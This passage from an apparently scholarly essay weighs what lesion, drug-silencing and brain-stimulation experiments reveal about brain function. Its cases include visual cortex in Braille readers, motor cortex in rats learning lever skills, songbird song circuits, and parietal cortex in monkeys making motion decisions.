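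Makin and Krakauer distrust the 1997 result, partly because pulses over the occipital cortex disrupted performance more than pulses over the sensorimotor hand area did. They argue that visual cortex should not contribute more to touch than somatosensory cortex does. But the size of a disruption need not measure the size of a contribution. If identifying a letter takes several steps in a row, each step may be indispensable, and the number of errors then depends on how badly the pulses disturb each one.

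An experiment on timing suggests that detecting a touch and identifying the character are separate steps. The researchers pressed a Braille character against a blind reader's finger and then delivered one pulse after a set delay. When the pulse reached the somatosensory cortex 20 to 40 milliseconds after the touch, readers sometimes didn't notice the touch, but when they did, they could name the character. When it reached the occipital cortex after 50 to 80 milliseconds, they usually noticed the touch but couldn't name the character. General distraction would not produce different errors at different moments. Occipital pulses spreading to the somatosensory cortex would not explain the results either, because readers would then have missed the touch altogether.

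The pulses could still have spread to other places. Rothwell (2018) estimates in *Transcranial brain stimulation* that a commonly used coil stimulates two to four square centimeters of cortex. Much of the primary visual cortex also lies inside a deep fold, where the pulses are weaker than at the surface. Makin and Krakauer are therefore right that these experiments don't settle whether the primary visual cortex itself contributes, although there is better evidence that the occipital cortex as a whole does.

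That evidence comes close to what the matched experiments proposed by Craver and colleagues require. The scans detected activity during the task, and the pulses impaired the task. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008) describes something like a stimulation experiment. It reports that single occipital pulses made some blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingers, and that where they felt the touch was related to the place stimulated. Sighted people saw only flashes of light. But feeling a touch is different from identifying a letter, and the result doesn't show that the pulses produced the same kind of activity as Braille does, so it is still unclear whether the matching condition is met.

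### A reader who lost Braille

Hamilton, Keenan and colleagues (2000), in *Alexia for Braille Following Bilateral Occipital Stroke in an Early Blind Woman*, describe a woman who had been blind from birth, had learned Braille at six and could read 120 to 150 symbols a minute. A stroke then permanently damaged both of her occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex, and she could no longer read Braille. She could feel the dots but could not tell which letters they formed.

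Her sense of touch seemed otherwise unchanged. She could judge how rough a surface was, tell coins apart and pick out her own house key. These abilities rule out numb fingers or general confusion as the reason she couldn't read, but not a loss of fine touch, because keys and coins differ much more than Braille letters, whose dots are only a couple of millimeters apart. Pascual-Leone adds that she could not judge the distance between Braille dots either, which suggests that she had lost more than the ability to read.

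Like much lesion evidence, the case concerns only one person, and the damage may have extended beyond the visual cortex because the arteries involved also supply the underside of the temporal lobes. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (2013) mentions a second case that does not depend on permanent damage. A blind man had trouble reading Braille while he was having visual hallucinations, and recovered when they stopped. But whatever caused the hallucinations could also have affected his reading in a way that did not involve the visual cortex.

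### Touch or language

Neither the pulses nor the stroke shows what the occipital cortex does with Braille. It might process the spatial pattern of the dots. That would explain why the dots felt flatter to Cohen's participants, why some participants felt extra dots, and why the stroke patient couldn't judge distances between dots. Pascual-Leone cites two experiments that would also fit this explanation, in which pulses over sighted people's visual cortex interfered with judging orientation by touch and the distance between Braille dots. The sighted participants in 1997 may have been unaffected because recognizing an embossed letter depends less on such judgments.

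The occipital cortex might instead, or in addition, help with language. In a 2004 experiment, blind people had to produce a verb to go with a noun, such as "eat" for "apple". Occipital pulses caused more mistakes, although the task involved no Braille. Most were verbs with the wrong meaning, such as "jump", and few were slurred or stuttered words, so the pulses did not simply interfere with speech. Makin and Krakauer think this suggests that the disruption of Braille reading may not have been sensory at all. But a problem with word meanings would not make dots feel flatter. Both explanations could be correct, since the pulses cover enough cortex to disturb more than one process.

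### Braille readers who can see

The people who went blind later in life show that reading Braille by touch doesn't require the contribution that the visual cortex makes in the early blind. Sighted people who learn Braille show that this contribution can also come and go. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* (2008), volunteers wore a blindfold for five days while they learned to tell Braille characters apart. On the fifth day, occipital pulses made them worse at the task, but didn't affect people who had not worn blindfolds in this way. A day after the blindfolds came off, the pulses no longer impaired the volunteers' performance, although they had kept their skill.

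Weak pulses probably don't explain this null result, because pulses to the same area had worked a day earlier. Most likely, the occipital cortex was contributing on the fifth day and had stopped by the sixth. If so, even the claim about the system must specify a time, because the same person can do the same task with a component one day and without it the next. The stroke patient evidently could not make this switch. Perhaps she had no other way to read after a lifetime of reading with her occipital cortex, but a single case is not enough to establish that.

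Longer training seems to involve visual areas even without a blindfold. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* (2016) studied sighted adults who took a nine-month Braille course. Afterward, the researchers stimulated nine participants' visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds to written words. The pulses made them less accurate at telling real Braille words from invented ones. The researchers concluded that the area is necessary for reading Braille words by touch. But the participants were slow readers, at 3 to 17 words a minute, and more errors in nine such people show that the area contributes to reading, not that it is strictly required. The paper's published reviews also raise the concern that pulses at the rate used are sometimes thought to excite cortex rather than suppress it.

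In another case, the activity made no measurable difference. *In a case of longstanding low vision regions of visual cortex* (Silson, Gouws and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on S, a 60-year-old man who had had very poor sight since about age six. He could read greatly enlarged print by eye and Braille by touch, at about 110 words a minute. The part of his visual cortex that normally handles the center of the visual field responded more to Braille letters on his finger than to visual patterns. Yet pulses to that area impaired touch no more in S than in three sighted people.

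The experiment had good controls. Pulses over the somatosensory cortex impaired S's touch, so the task was hard enough to reveal a deficit, and the occipital pulses impaired his vision, so they were strong enough to disrupt visual processing. But each condition had only 30 scored trials, and S had to recognize one of four letters under his finger, not read a text. With those reservations, the occipital activity in S seems to have been only correlated with the task. A brain scan could not have distinguished him from the blind readers in whom similar activity contributed to reading Braille.

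### New functions or old ones

In *Neural Reorganization Following Sensory Loss*, Merabet and Pascual-Leone (2009) describe results like Cohen's as part of a general pattern in which the remaining senses recruit the brain areas of a lost sense, and this lets people compensate for the loss. Makin and Krakauer argue that blindness only strengthens connections and abilities that sighted people already have. They don't call this reorganization, a word they reserve for cases where an area receives a new kind of input, performs a new computation on it, and thereby affects behavior.

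The blindfold experiment supports the view that the input to visual cortex was already there, since five days is too short a time to grow new long-distance connections. Evidence that the computation also stays the same comes from areas that seem to keep their old specialties. One visual area responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people and to body shapes felt by hand in blind people. The clearest example comes from cats. Researchers cooled an area of auditory cortex that hearing cats use to locate sounds. Hearing cats could still locate things by sight, but cats deafened soon after birth almost entirely lost that ability on one side. The area had apparently gone on locating things, using sight instead of sound. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision.

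Makin and Krakauer also cite children born with dense cataracts who had surgery as late as age 12. They could see something immediately after surgery and even experienced a standard visual illusion, which would be surprising if their visual cortex had taken on another function. However, the children may have had some sight before the operation, which could have kept their visual circuits working.

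This dispute is separate from whether the occipital cortex is part of Braille reading. An area that performs its original function on signals from the fingers could be as much a part of the process as one that has acquired a new function. The dispute matters more for identifying what the area does in blind people, because if Makin and Krakauer are right, studies of sighted people are a good guide to it.

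Matuszewski, Bola and colleagues (2025), in *Similar computational hierarchies for reading and speech in the occipital cortex*, tested this with 13 people blind from birth, who read Braille, and 13 sighted people, who read print. Participants decided whether a string of letters was a real word while pairs of magnetic pulses were applied to the brain at different times after the string appeared. Pulses over early visual cortex slowed responses in both groups, even when applied about 60 to 100 milliseconds after the string appeared. Pulses over the visual word form area slowed responses only from about 160 milliseconds. Pulses over early visual cortex delayed blind readers by about 120 milliseconds and sighted readers by about 40, but this was 6 to 7 percent of the usual response time in both groups. The pulses did not cause more errors, probably because the task was easy.

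The similar order suggests that early visual cortex performs an early step in both kinds of reading. In scans of the blind participants, early visual cortex also responded about as strongly to meaningless full cells of six dots as to words, whereas the visual word form area responded more strongly to words and wordlike strings. But the timings are hard to compare directly, because sighted people take in a short word at a glance, while a blind reader moving at a typical 7.5 characters a second has covered only about two letters by 300 milliseconds, when the last pulses arrived.

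The results for speech fit the theory of old functions less well. Early visual cortex responded to spoken words in the blind participants, but in the sighted participants, who listened with their eyes closed, its activity fell below the resting level. Early pulses there also slowed the blind participants' decisions about spoken words more than their decisions about invented ones, although this effect was barely significant and came from an exploratory analysis. Matuszewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which speech did activate early visual cortex in sighted people, so the response may not be new. But the pulses did not affect how their own sighted participants handled speech. If blindness only strengthens existing abilities, a more sensitive experiment should find such an effect in sighted people.

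## Motor cortex in rats that have learned a movement

The blindfolded volunteers seem to have used their occipital cortex for a task on one day but not on the next. Researchers could only disturb that area briefly with magnetic pulses, whereas in rats they can destroy a brain area before or after the animal learns a task. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard has done this with motor cortex, which most neuroscientists regard as the main controller of voluntary movement in mammals.

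### A skill that survives without motor cortex

In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) describe the training in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, which used the same task. At first the rat gets water for any gap between 200 and 1,100 milliseconds. The apparatus then narrows the range as the rat improves, and gives more water for gaps closer to 700 milliseconds. After a failed attempt, the rat has to leave the lever alone for 1.2 seconds. Over about a month, each rat develops its own routine, with extra movements that fill the time between the presses, and repeats it almost identically from trial to trial.

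Once the rats had mastered the task, Kawai and colleagues destroyed their motor cortex on both sides of the brain. On their first day back at the lever, the rats used the same routines as before surgery. In slides titled *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, Ölveczky reports that the lesions significantly affected only 1 of 11 rats. The laboratory also compared 11 rats that lost their motor cortex before training with 15 intact rats, and the lesioned rats could not learn the task. Kawai and colleagues suggest that motor cortex "tutors" circuits beneath the cortex, which can then carry out the skill without it.

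The researchers deliberately chose a task that doesn't require dexterity. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette, in *Creatures of habit* (2015), that earlier studies had concentrated on fine movements, which motor cortex lesions often impair severely. He and many others had wrongly generalized from those studies to all learned movements. The lever task result doesn't show that rats can handle food without motor cortex, let alone that people can play the piano without it.

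Recordings alone would not have revealed this result, because motor cortex is active during learned movements. *Corticostriatal dynamics encode the refinement of specific behavioral variability during skill learning* (2015) reports recordings from seven mice learning to press a lever in fast sequences. At first, the firing of neurons in primary motor cortex varied a lot from one sequence to the next, but it became more consistent with training. A researcher who saw this change as the animals improved could easily conclude that motor cortex was now controlling the sequence. In *Chronic stability of single-channel neurophysiological correlates*, Bundy, Guggenmos and colleagues (2019) studied activity in rat motor cortex that accompanied both a simple lever press and the more delicate task of retrieving a food pellet.

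### Silencing does more harm than destruction

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced part of motor cortex in five rats that had mastered the lever task. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing, on the side of the brain opposite each rat's preferred paw. When the rats returned to the lever an hour and a half later, they rarely got the timing right, and their usual paw movements were disrupted. With larger doses, two of the rats made only a few single presses and earned no water. Yet the standard injection reached far less tissue than the lesions that had left the skill intact.

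The laboratory found this discrepancy by accident. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015), Ölveczky damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, then destroyed the whole area to see whether the effect would be the same. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

Otchy and colleagues also used light to activate motor cortex neurons in five other rats at the moment of the first press. The light was too weak to make a resting rat move, but it disrupted both the timing and the movements of the learned skill. This shows that motor cortex can influence the skill, but not that it normally does.

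Slonina and colleagues concluded that rapidly silencing an area shows which tasks it is normally involved in. By that rule, motor cortex is involved in the lever task, and the lesioned rats must have found another way to do it. Otchy and colleagues suspected instead that the sudden loss of input had disrupted other circuits, which could have done the task once they had adjusted. They tested this idea in songbirds because researchers knew much more about which circuits produce song than about which produce the rats' routines.

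### A disturbed nucleus in songbirds

A male zebra finch learns a courtship song when young and repeats it for the rest of his life. A cluster of neurons called HVC probably sets the song's timing, and a smaller cluster, Nif, sends it excitatory signals. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif in five birds, which began singing again two days later with songs much as before. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of young finches.

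Birds that have lost HVC also babble, with syllables of similar lengths. This suggested that silencing Nif had disabled HVC. The drug did not seem to have leaked into HVC, because injecting the same dose closer to HVC did not affect the song.

To see what happens in the hours after a lesion, the researchers needed birds that would sing sooner than two days after surgery. They implanted electrodes in advance, waited until the birds were moving about freely, and then destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In four of 11 birds, the current destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif. HVC's resting activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. The birds began singing again after a little over an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Even when the song sounded normal, the pattern of activity in HVC was very different from the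 pattern before the lesion.

By the second day the song was reliably back to normal. By the third, HVC's activity differed from its old pattern no more than normal drift would explain. HVC's activity had initially changed more when the current destroyed more of Nif, so the disturbance probably came from losing Nif and not from the shock itself.

To explain the recovery, the researchers also modeled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each link sets off the next, with extra excitation from Nif. Without Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped before the end. When the researchers let each neuron adjust its threshold to restore its usual level of activity, the chain worked again. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off early after the lesion, and then recovered.

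HVC did compensate for the loss of Nif in one sense, because it changed and the change restored the song. But it seems to have regained its own function without taking over any other. Otchy and colleagues call a component "instructive" if it supplies information that the behavior needs, and "permissive" if it supplies no such information but the behavior still fails when the component suddenly stops. They consider Nif permissive for adult song and motor cortex permissive for the rats' skill. A permissive component is similar to a standing condition such as oxygen, except that the brain can adjust to losing a permissive component but not to losing oxygen.

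The evidence is much better for the birds than for the rats, because the researchers watched the disturbed circuit fail and recover in the birds. In the rats, they saw only that behavior failed under the drug and was normal days after a lesion.

### Telling disturbance from compensation

Many researchers draw the opposite conclusion from such conflicts. Guo and colleagues (2015), for example, argue that older methods of disabling cortex allow compensation to develop, and they used optogenetic silencing to minimize it. On this view, we can learn what motor cortex normally does from the rats given muscimol, while the lesioned rats show only what the rest of the brain can do without it. Both explanations predict that the skill fails at first and returns later, so we can't use that pattern to tell which is right. Three kinds of evidence could help distinguish them.

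The first is whether recovery requires practice. Circuits that have to learn a new function should need practice, and Otchy and colleagues chose skills that animals don't practice in ordinary life. The lesioned rats had no access to the task for 5 to 10 days, and then performed their old routines. If they had relearned the task, they would probably have settled on different routines, since each rat develops its own. Recovery doesn't always work this way. Silencing the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, stops mice from detecting a pole, but Technology Networks' *The Brain Bounces Back* reports that activity after permanent damage to it helps mice recover.

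Recordings from the remaining circuits can also help, because a circuit that is only disturbed should return to its earlier pattern of activity, as HVC did, while one that takes on a new function should develop a new pattern.

The third kind of evidence comes from also removing the suspected substitute. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato and colleagues silenced secondary motor cortex on one side. This impaired mice's eye movements toward the opposite side, but the impairment largely disappeared after several days of repeated silencing. The other hemisphere seems to have compensated, because its neurons had changed which movements they responded to, and silencing both hemispheres abolished the recovered movements. *Arm Control and its Recovery after Selective Lesions of Sensorimotor Cortex and the Red Nucleus*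 (2026) found similar evidence in monkeys, which recover much less well from cortical damage if they have already lost the red nucleus, a structure in the brainstem.

Otchy and colleagues had only the first kind of evidence for their rats. That evidence makes relearning unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a backup circuit that could already produce the routine and took a few days to come into use. To test for one, researchers had to find out which circuits carry out the skill.

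### From motor cortex to the striatum

One likely place was the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that receives signals from both motor cortex and the thalamus. The outer part of the striatum is essential for the lever routine. Rats that lose this part go back to the simple presses they made at the start of training.

Wolff and colleagues silenced only the motor cortex neurons that send signals to this part of the striatum. They injected one virus into the striatum, where it entered nerve endings and traveled back to their cell bodies. They injected a second virus into motor cortex. It made neurons produce a tetanus toxin that stops them from passing on signals, but only if the first virus had also reached them. The method silenced about half of the targeted neurons.

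When the researchers silenced half of the neurons before training, none of the rats mastered the task within 30,000 trials, although all the control animals did. Some rats still failed after more than 60,000 trials. Silencing the neurons after training did not impair the rats' performance. Since the same method prevented learning, these neurons matter much less once the rat has learned the task. They may still contribute, because the half that was not silenced might have been enough to maintain the skill.

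Silencing neurons that run from the thalamus to the striatum had the opposite effect. Trained rats still pressed the lever for water, but they lost the 700-millisecond timing and their individual routines, and all pressed in much the same way. Further training didn't bring the skill back, whereas the disturbance that Otchy and colleagues saw in songbirds passed within days.

The thalamus result also makes it unlikely that motor cortex and the circuits beneath it can each produce the whole routine without the other, as A and B could in the toy network. When the thalamic neurons were silenced, the rats could not produce the routine even though motor cortex was intact. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those neurons also have branches that reach motor cortex, so silencing them may have deprived it of signals too.

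To find where the memory of the skill is stored, Wolff and colleagues injected trained rats with ZIP, a drug that reverses the strengthening of connections between neurons. Injections into the outer striatum erased the skill, which the rats then relearned in about 25,000 trials, while injections into motor cortex had no lasting effect. The learned routine therefore seems to depend on strengthened connections in the striatum, and the researchers propose that signals from motor cortex guide the strengthening while the rat learns. Motor cortex would then be a cause of the skill without being part of its performance.

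All these tests came at least five days after surgery, so they don't show what motor cortex was doing the day before surgery. Mice that practice a forelimb movement for months provide some evidence that avoids this problem. Rapid silencing of primary motor cortex impairs their movement in the early and middle stages of training, but not in the late stage. The silencing is too brief for other circuits to adapt, so compensation can't easily explain the late-stage result. The sudden loss of input also doesn't disrupt whatever is producing the movement at that stage.

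### The same sequence after different training

Some skills still depend on motor cortex however long an animal practices them. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats on a "piano task", in which a rat makes three presses on a set of three levers in a prescribed order. Each press must be on a different lever from the one before, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible sequences, and a rat that guesses will be right 8.33 percent of the time.

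Six rats practiced a single sequence of lever presses until it was automatic. Seven others had four training sessions a night. In three of those sessions, the correct sequence changed every six trials. Lights showed the rats which lever to press for the first three trials, and they had to repeat the sequence from memory for the next three. In the fourth session they practiced one fixed sequence, as the first group did. The researchers then destroyed motor cortex on both sides in all 13 rats.

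| Training | Sequence tested | Performance after the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence only (6 rats) | Fixed | Five of six returned to their earlier level within days |
| Cued and fixed sequences (7 rats) | Cued by lights or memory | Not significantly different from chance in the first week, and still below the earlier level after a month of training |
| Cued and fixed sequences (the same 7 rats) | Fixed | Not significantly better than chance in the first week, and no recovery with extended training |

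The sixth rat in the first group had learned to reach the levers in a contorted posture, which may have required dexterity that only motor cortex provides. The seven rats had clearly lost most of what they had learned, but with so few animals, "not significantly different from chance" doesn't show that they were merely guessing.

On the cued task, the lesioned rats mostly erred by turning to the wrong lever and pressing it. Barriers separated the levers, so a rat had to move its body to get from one to the next. The rats could still press single levers on cue, so clumsiness doesn't explain their failures. Mizes and colleagues conclude that motor cortex passes on information about which movement should come next, while circuits beneath it can produce the individual movements.

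The bottom row of the table is the most surprising because, before surgery, the two groups performed the fixed sequence equally well, with similar speed and consistency, after a similar number of trials. An observer could not have told from their behavior which rats needed motor cortex for the sequence. What else an animal has learned can therefore affect whether a component is part of how it does a task.

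These results also bear on the dispute about compensation. If other circuits could take over a fixed sequence within days of a lesion, they should have done so in both groups. In the seven rats, they had not done so even after a month or more. The difference between the groups must have existed before the surgery, presumably because the first group's sequence had already moved out of motor cortex. The first group also serves as a control for off-target damage, since the same lesion did them no lasting harm.

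Mizes and colleagues explain the difference with a small artificial network that has a "motor cortex" module and a "striatum" module. The striatum module receives information only about the movements just made, not about the lights, and it gradually takes over any sequence in which the last movement predicts the next. It can learn to produce a center press after a left press if the center press always comes next, but not if a right press comes next on some trials. In that case, the network continues to rely on the motor cortex module even during the fixed sequence. Disabling the motor cortex module had the same effects as the lesions in rats.

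The model shows that the explanation is possible, but its behavior is unsurprising, because its designers gave input about the lights only to the motor cortex module and chose a learning rule that encourages the striatum to take over. A better test would be to check the model's prediction that a fixed sequence will become independent of motor cortex if the cued task uses different movements, such as nose pokes instead of lever presses. The researchers also cite a related finding in mice, in which several cortical areas were essential for a simple navigation task only if the animals had previously trained on a harder one.

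Baumgartner and Casini's warning about combining experiments from different backgrounds applies here. A researcher who recorded motor cortex in rats with one kind of training and then lesioned it in rats with the other could reach the wrong conclusion about both groups.

### Two hemispheres that can replace each other

In the lever task, silencing motor cortex disrupted a skill that didn't seem to depend on it. A component can also contribute to a task even though silencing it has little effect, as A and B did in the toy network. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) found a case of this in a part of mouse cortex that prepares tongue movements. The mouse feels with its whiskers where a pole is, waits for a signal, and then licks left or right depending on the pole's position. During the wait, neurons in both hemispheres fire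 differently depending on which way the mouse will lick.

The researchers used light to silence this area in one hemisphere for part of the wait. The mice still usually licked the correct way, and the activity that distinguished left from right quickly returned to the silenced side. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, this activity did not return.

Each hemisphere can store the choice and restore it to the other, so an experimenter who silenced only one side might have concluded that the area contributes little to remembering the choice. Cutting the fibers between the hemispheres confirmed that each one can maintain the activity independently. The recovery was quick and required no practice, so it was due to redundancy, not learning. Similarly, some attention heads in language models take over immediately when researchers remove others.

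The redundancy between hemispheres varies from mouse to mouse. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, silenced one hemisphere while recording from both. Averaged over 27 mice, silencing one side for part of the wait reduced correct choices only from 83.9 to 77.3 percent. In many mice, each hemisphere kept its choice signal while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also eliminated the choice signal in the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left. Those mice recovered less well after the left side was silenced.

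In the standard version of the task, mice feel the pole with their right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. Chen and colleagues also trained mice with the pole on the left, and in those mice the right hemisphere tended to drive the left. The whiskers a mouse had learned to use partly determined which hemisphere it needed most.

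## Parietal neurons during perceptual decisions in monkeys

In the mice that prepared to lick left or right, silencing one hemisphere often did little because the other could restore the choice. The same problem complicates a long dispute about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in monkeys, a strip of cortex toward the back of the brain. Activity in LIP looks so much like a decision forming that many neuroscientists thought it was the decision process itself.

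### Accumulating evidence about moving dots

In the standard task, a monkey looks at the center of a screen while a cloud of dots flickers. Some of the dots move together, for example to the left, and the rest appear in random places. The monkey reports the overall direction by looking at one of two targets, and gets juice if it chooses correctly. The share of dots that move together, called the coherence, determines how hard the task is.

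The usual explanation of the monkeys' behavior is that they add up noisy evidence until they have enough. In the simplest model, evidence for "right" is positive and evidence for "left" is negative. The running total starts at zero and drifts toward the correct answer at an average rate of κC, where C is the coherence and κ is the monkey's sensitivity to motion, while random noise pushes it up and down. The monkey chooses right if the total reaches a threshold B, and left if it reaches −B. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then:

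- Probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2κCB))
- Average decision time in seconds = (B / κC) × tanh(κCB)

Suppose κ is 10 and B is 1. At a coherence of 3.2 percent, the monkey is right 65 percent of the time and takes 0.97 seconds on average. At 12.8 percent, it is right 93 percent of the time and takes 0.67 seconds. Raising the threshold B to 1.3 increases accuracy on the weaker motion to 70 percent, but the decision then takes 1.6 seconds. The model explains why monkeys are faster and more accurate when the motion is stronger, and how they can trade speed for accuracy.

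The evidence probably comes from the middle temporal area (MT), where each neuron fires most for motion in one direction. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) explain in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* that the activity of neurons that prefer right minus the activity of neurons that prefer left is a good measure of the evidence at each moment.

LIP seemed to keep a running total of the evidence. An LIP neuron responds to one part of the visual field, and fires when the monkey is preparing to look there. If one of the targets is in that part, the neuron's average activity rises before the monkey chooses that target, and rises faster when the motion is stronger. Just before the eye movement, it reaches about the same level however strong the motion was, as if it had hit a threshold. *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*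 identifies the mechanism of decision with activity that outlasts sensory and motor events, accumulates evidence for and against the alternatives, and is related to the intention to move. LIP activity has all of these properties. But Huk, Katz and Yates (2017), in *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, point out that theories of decision-making shaped how researchers interpreted LIP activity, as well as being shaped by it.

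### Silencing both areas

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area with muscimol, the drug Otchy and colleagues used in rats. The monkeys usually saw a grid of 19 small striped patches instead of dots, and some of the patches drifted in the same direction.

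The researchers measured how closely each neuron's activity was related to the monkey's choices by calculating its choice probability. This is the chance that the neuron fired more on a trial in which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred option than on a trial with identical motion in which it chose the other option. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's firing is unrelated to the choice, and 1 means the firing predicts the choice perfectly.

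| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5 percent | 3.7 percent (not significant) |

LIP neurons predicted the choice much better than MT neurons did, but silencing them made no detectable difference to the monkeys' performance. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests the true loss could have been as large as 9 percent, still far smaller than the loss from silencing MT. When the researchers moved the motion to a part of the screen that the silenced MT neurons did not cover, performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy.

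Electrodes a millimeter from the injection showed that the neurons had stopped firing, so the null result in LIP was not due to the drug failing to work. The monkeys also did a control task in which two targets flashed briefly and, after a delay, the monkey could look toward either one for a reward. After the injection, monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9 percent less often, and their eye movements toward that side were less accurate. LIP therefore affected where the monkeys looked when they had a free choice, even though silencing it did not measurably affect their judgments of motion.

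Katz and colleagues concluded that a strong correlation between an area's activity and a decision does not show that the area computes the decision. LIP activity might reflect signals sent back from areas that do compute it, or might develop through long training. An earlier experiment had found that electrically stimulating LIP shifted monkeys' choices, but they replied that the current can also activate connected areas. They acknowledged that LIP might contribute to the decision alongside other areas that can make it without LIP.

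### The other LIP

One such area is the LIP in the other hemisphere. Each LIP mainly represents targets on the opposite side, so researchers often describe the decision as a race between two accumulators, one for each target. Evidence for the right-hand target raises one total and tends to lower the other. Either LIP alone could therefore indicate the direction, with high activity favoring its own target and low activity favoring the other. If later stages can use either LIP, silencing one may only bias the monkey against one target, or may have no effect if those stages can correct for the imbalance.

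Katz and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of the unsilenced LIP by placing both targets on the side represented by the silenced LIP. In six sessions they still saw no clear change in performance. This makes it less likely that the unsilenced LIP explains the null result, but the frontal eye field, parts of the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure that helps direct eye movements) also show decision-related activity. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes scans in which activity increased in both hemispheres, including in the frontal eye field, after one LIP was silenced. The increases may have been compensatory, but the scans alone can't show that they helped the monkeys.

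### Silencing the part of LIP that covers the dots

Katz and colleagues had placed a target, rather than the moving patches, in the part of the visual field covered by the silenced neurons. They did this because the ramps occur in neurons that respond to a target, but they noted that nobody had yet tested placing the patches there. Zhou and Freedman (2019) tested this in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, using a task that separated judging the stimulus from planning the eye movement. Monkeys reported what they had seen by looking at a target of a particular color, and the colored targets could change places, so a monkey could judge the motion without knowing which way it would have to look.

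Silencing LIP in one hemisphere impaired the monkeys' decisions, and did so more when the moving stimulus was in the affected part of the visual field than when the targets were. LIP therefore seems to contribute to these decisions, but this result gives little support to the theory that the ramps are the running total. If they were, silencing the neurons that respond to the targets should have done at least as much harm. LIP might instead help monkeys evaluate a stimulus or pay attention to it. Wardak, Olivier and Duhamel (2002), in *Saccadic Target Selection Deficits after Lateral Intraparietal Area Inactivation in Monkeys*, had already found that silencing LIP impaired the selection of a target among several, but not eye movements to a single target.

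### A bias that fades

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that Katz and colleagues had silenced too little of LIP and that the monkeys had compensated for the loss. They first mapped the region where neurons stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, which was 6 to 10 millimeters long and 3 to 7 millimeters deep. Then, on one side of the brain, they silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as the earlier studies had, and tracked the monkeys' choices from the first trials onward.

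Two of the four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The other two saw a flash on each side of the screen and reported which came first. Three monkeys received muscimol. The researchers gave the fourth a virus that made its LIP neurons produce an artificial receptor, and then silenced those neurons with a drug that acts on the receptor.

In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In pooled data from the sessions that began with a clear bias, monkeys were initially right on about 60 percent of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80 to 100 percent when it was on the other. The bias then shrank and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

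Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout each session, even though the monkeys' performance on the decision task recovered. At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. So the silencing was still affecting their behavior outside the decision task.

Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other parts of the brain compensated, and that a null result therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from the silenced area. The general point is right, but fading alone doesn't explain Katz and colleagues' null result, because they also looked for changes over time and saw no bias at the start of their sessions. In 13 sessions they tested the monkeys while the drug was going in. The amount of cortex silenced may explain more of the difference, although Katz and colleagues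 found no larger effect with larger doses. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the striped patches were so easy to see that monkeys had little reason to accumulate evidence. Katz and colleagues found no impairment with ordinary moving dots either, but they tested these in only two sessions.

It is also unclear what the bias implies about LIP's role. Losing one of two accumulators would bias a monkey against the corresponding target, but so would neglecting that side of space or expecting less reward there. In the motion task, the dots were on the unaffected side, so a failure to see them would not explain the bias, but the monkeys might still have neglected the target. A loss of sensitivity to motion would more strongly suggest that LIP accumulates evidence, but the effects on sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey.

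The recovery also has more than one possible explanation. Another area might have taken over LIP's function, or the monkeys might have learned to choose the neglected target more often because their bias meant they earned less juice. The early bias might even have been a temporary off-target effect, like the one in the songbirds.

### Compensation within a third of a second

Fetsch and colleagues found that monkeys can also compensate for silencing in MT, an area that researchers already had good reason to think contributes to judging motion. The team used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction, in two monkeys over 23 sessions. The light came on in a random half of the trials. In some trials, the monkey could decline to choose a direction and take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead. Whether it did so showed how confident it was.

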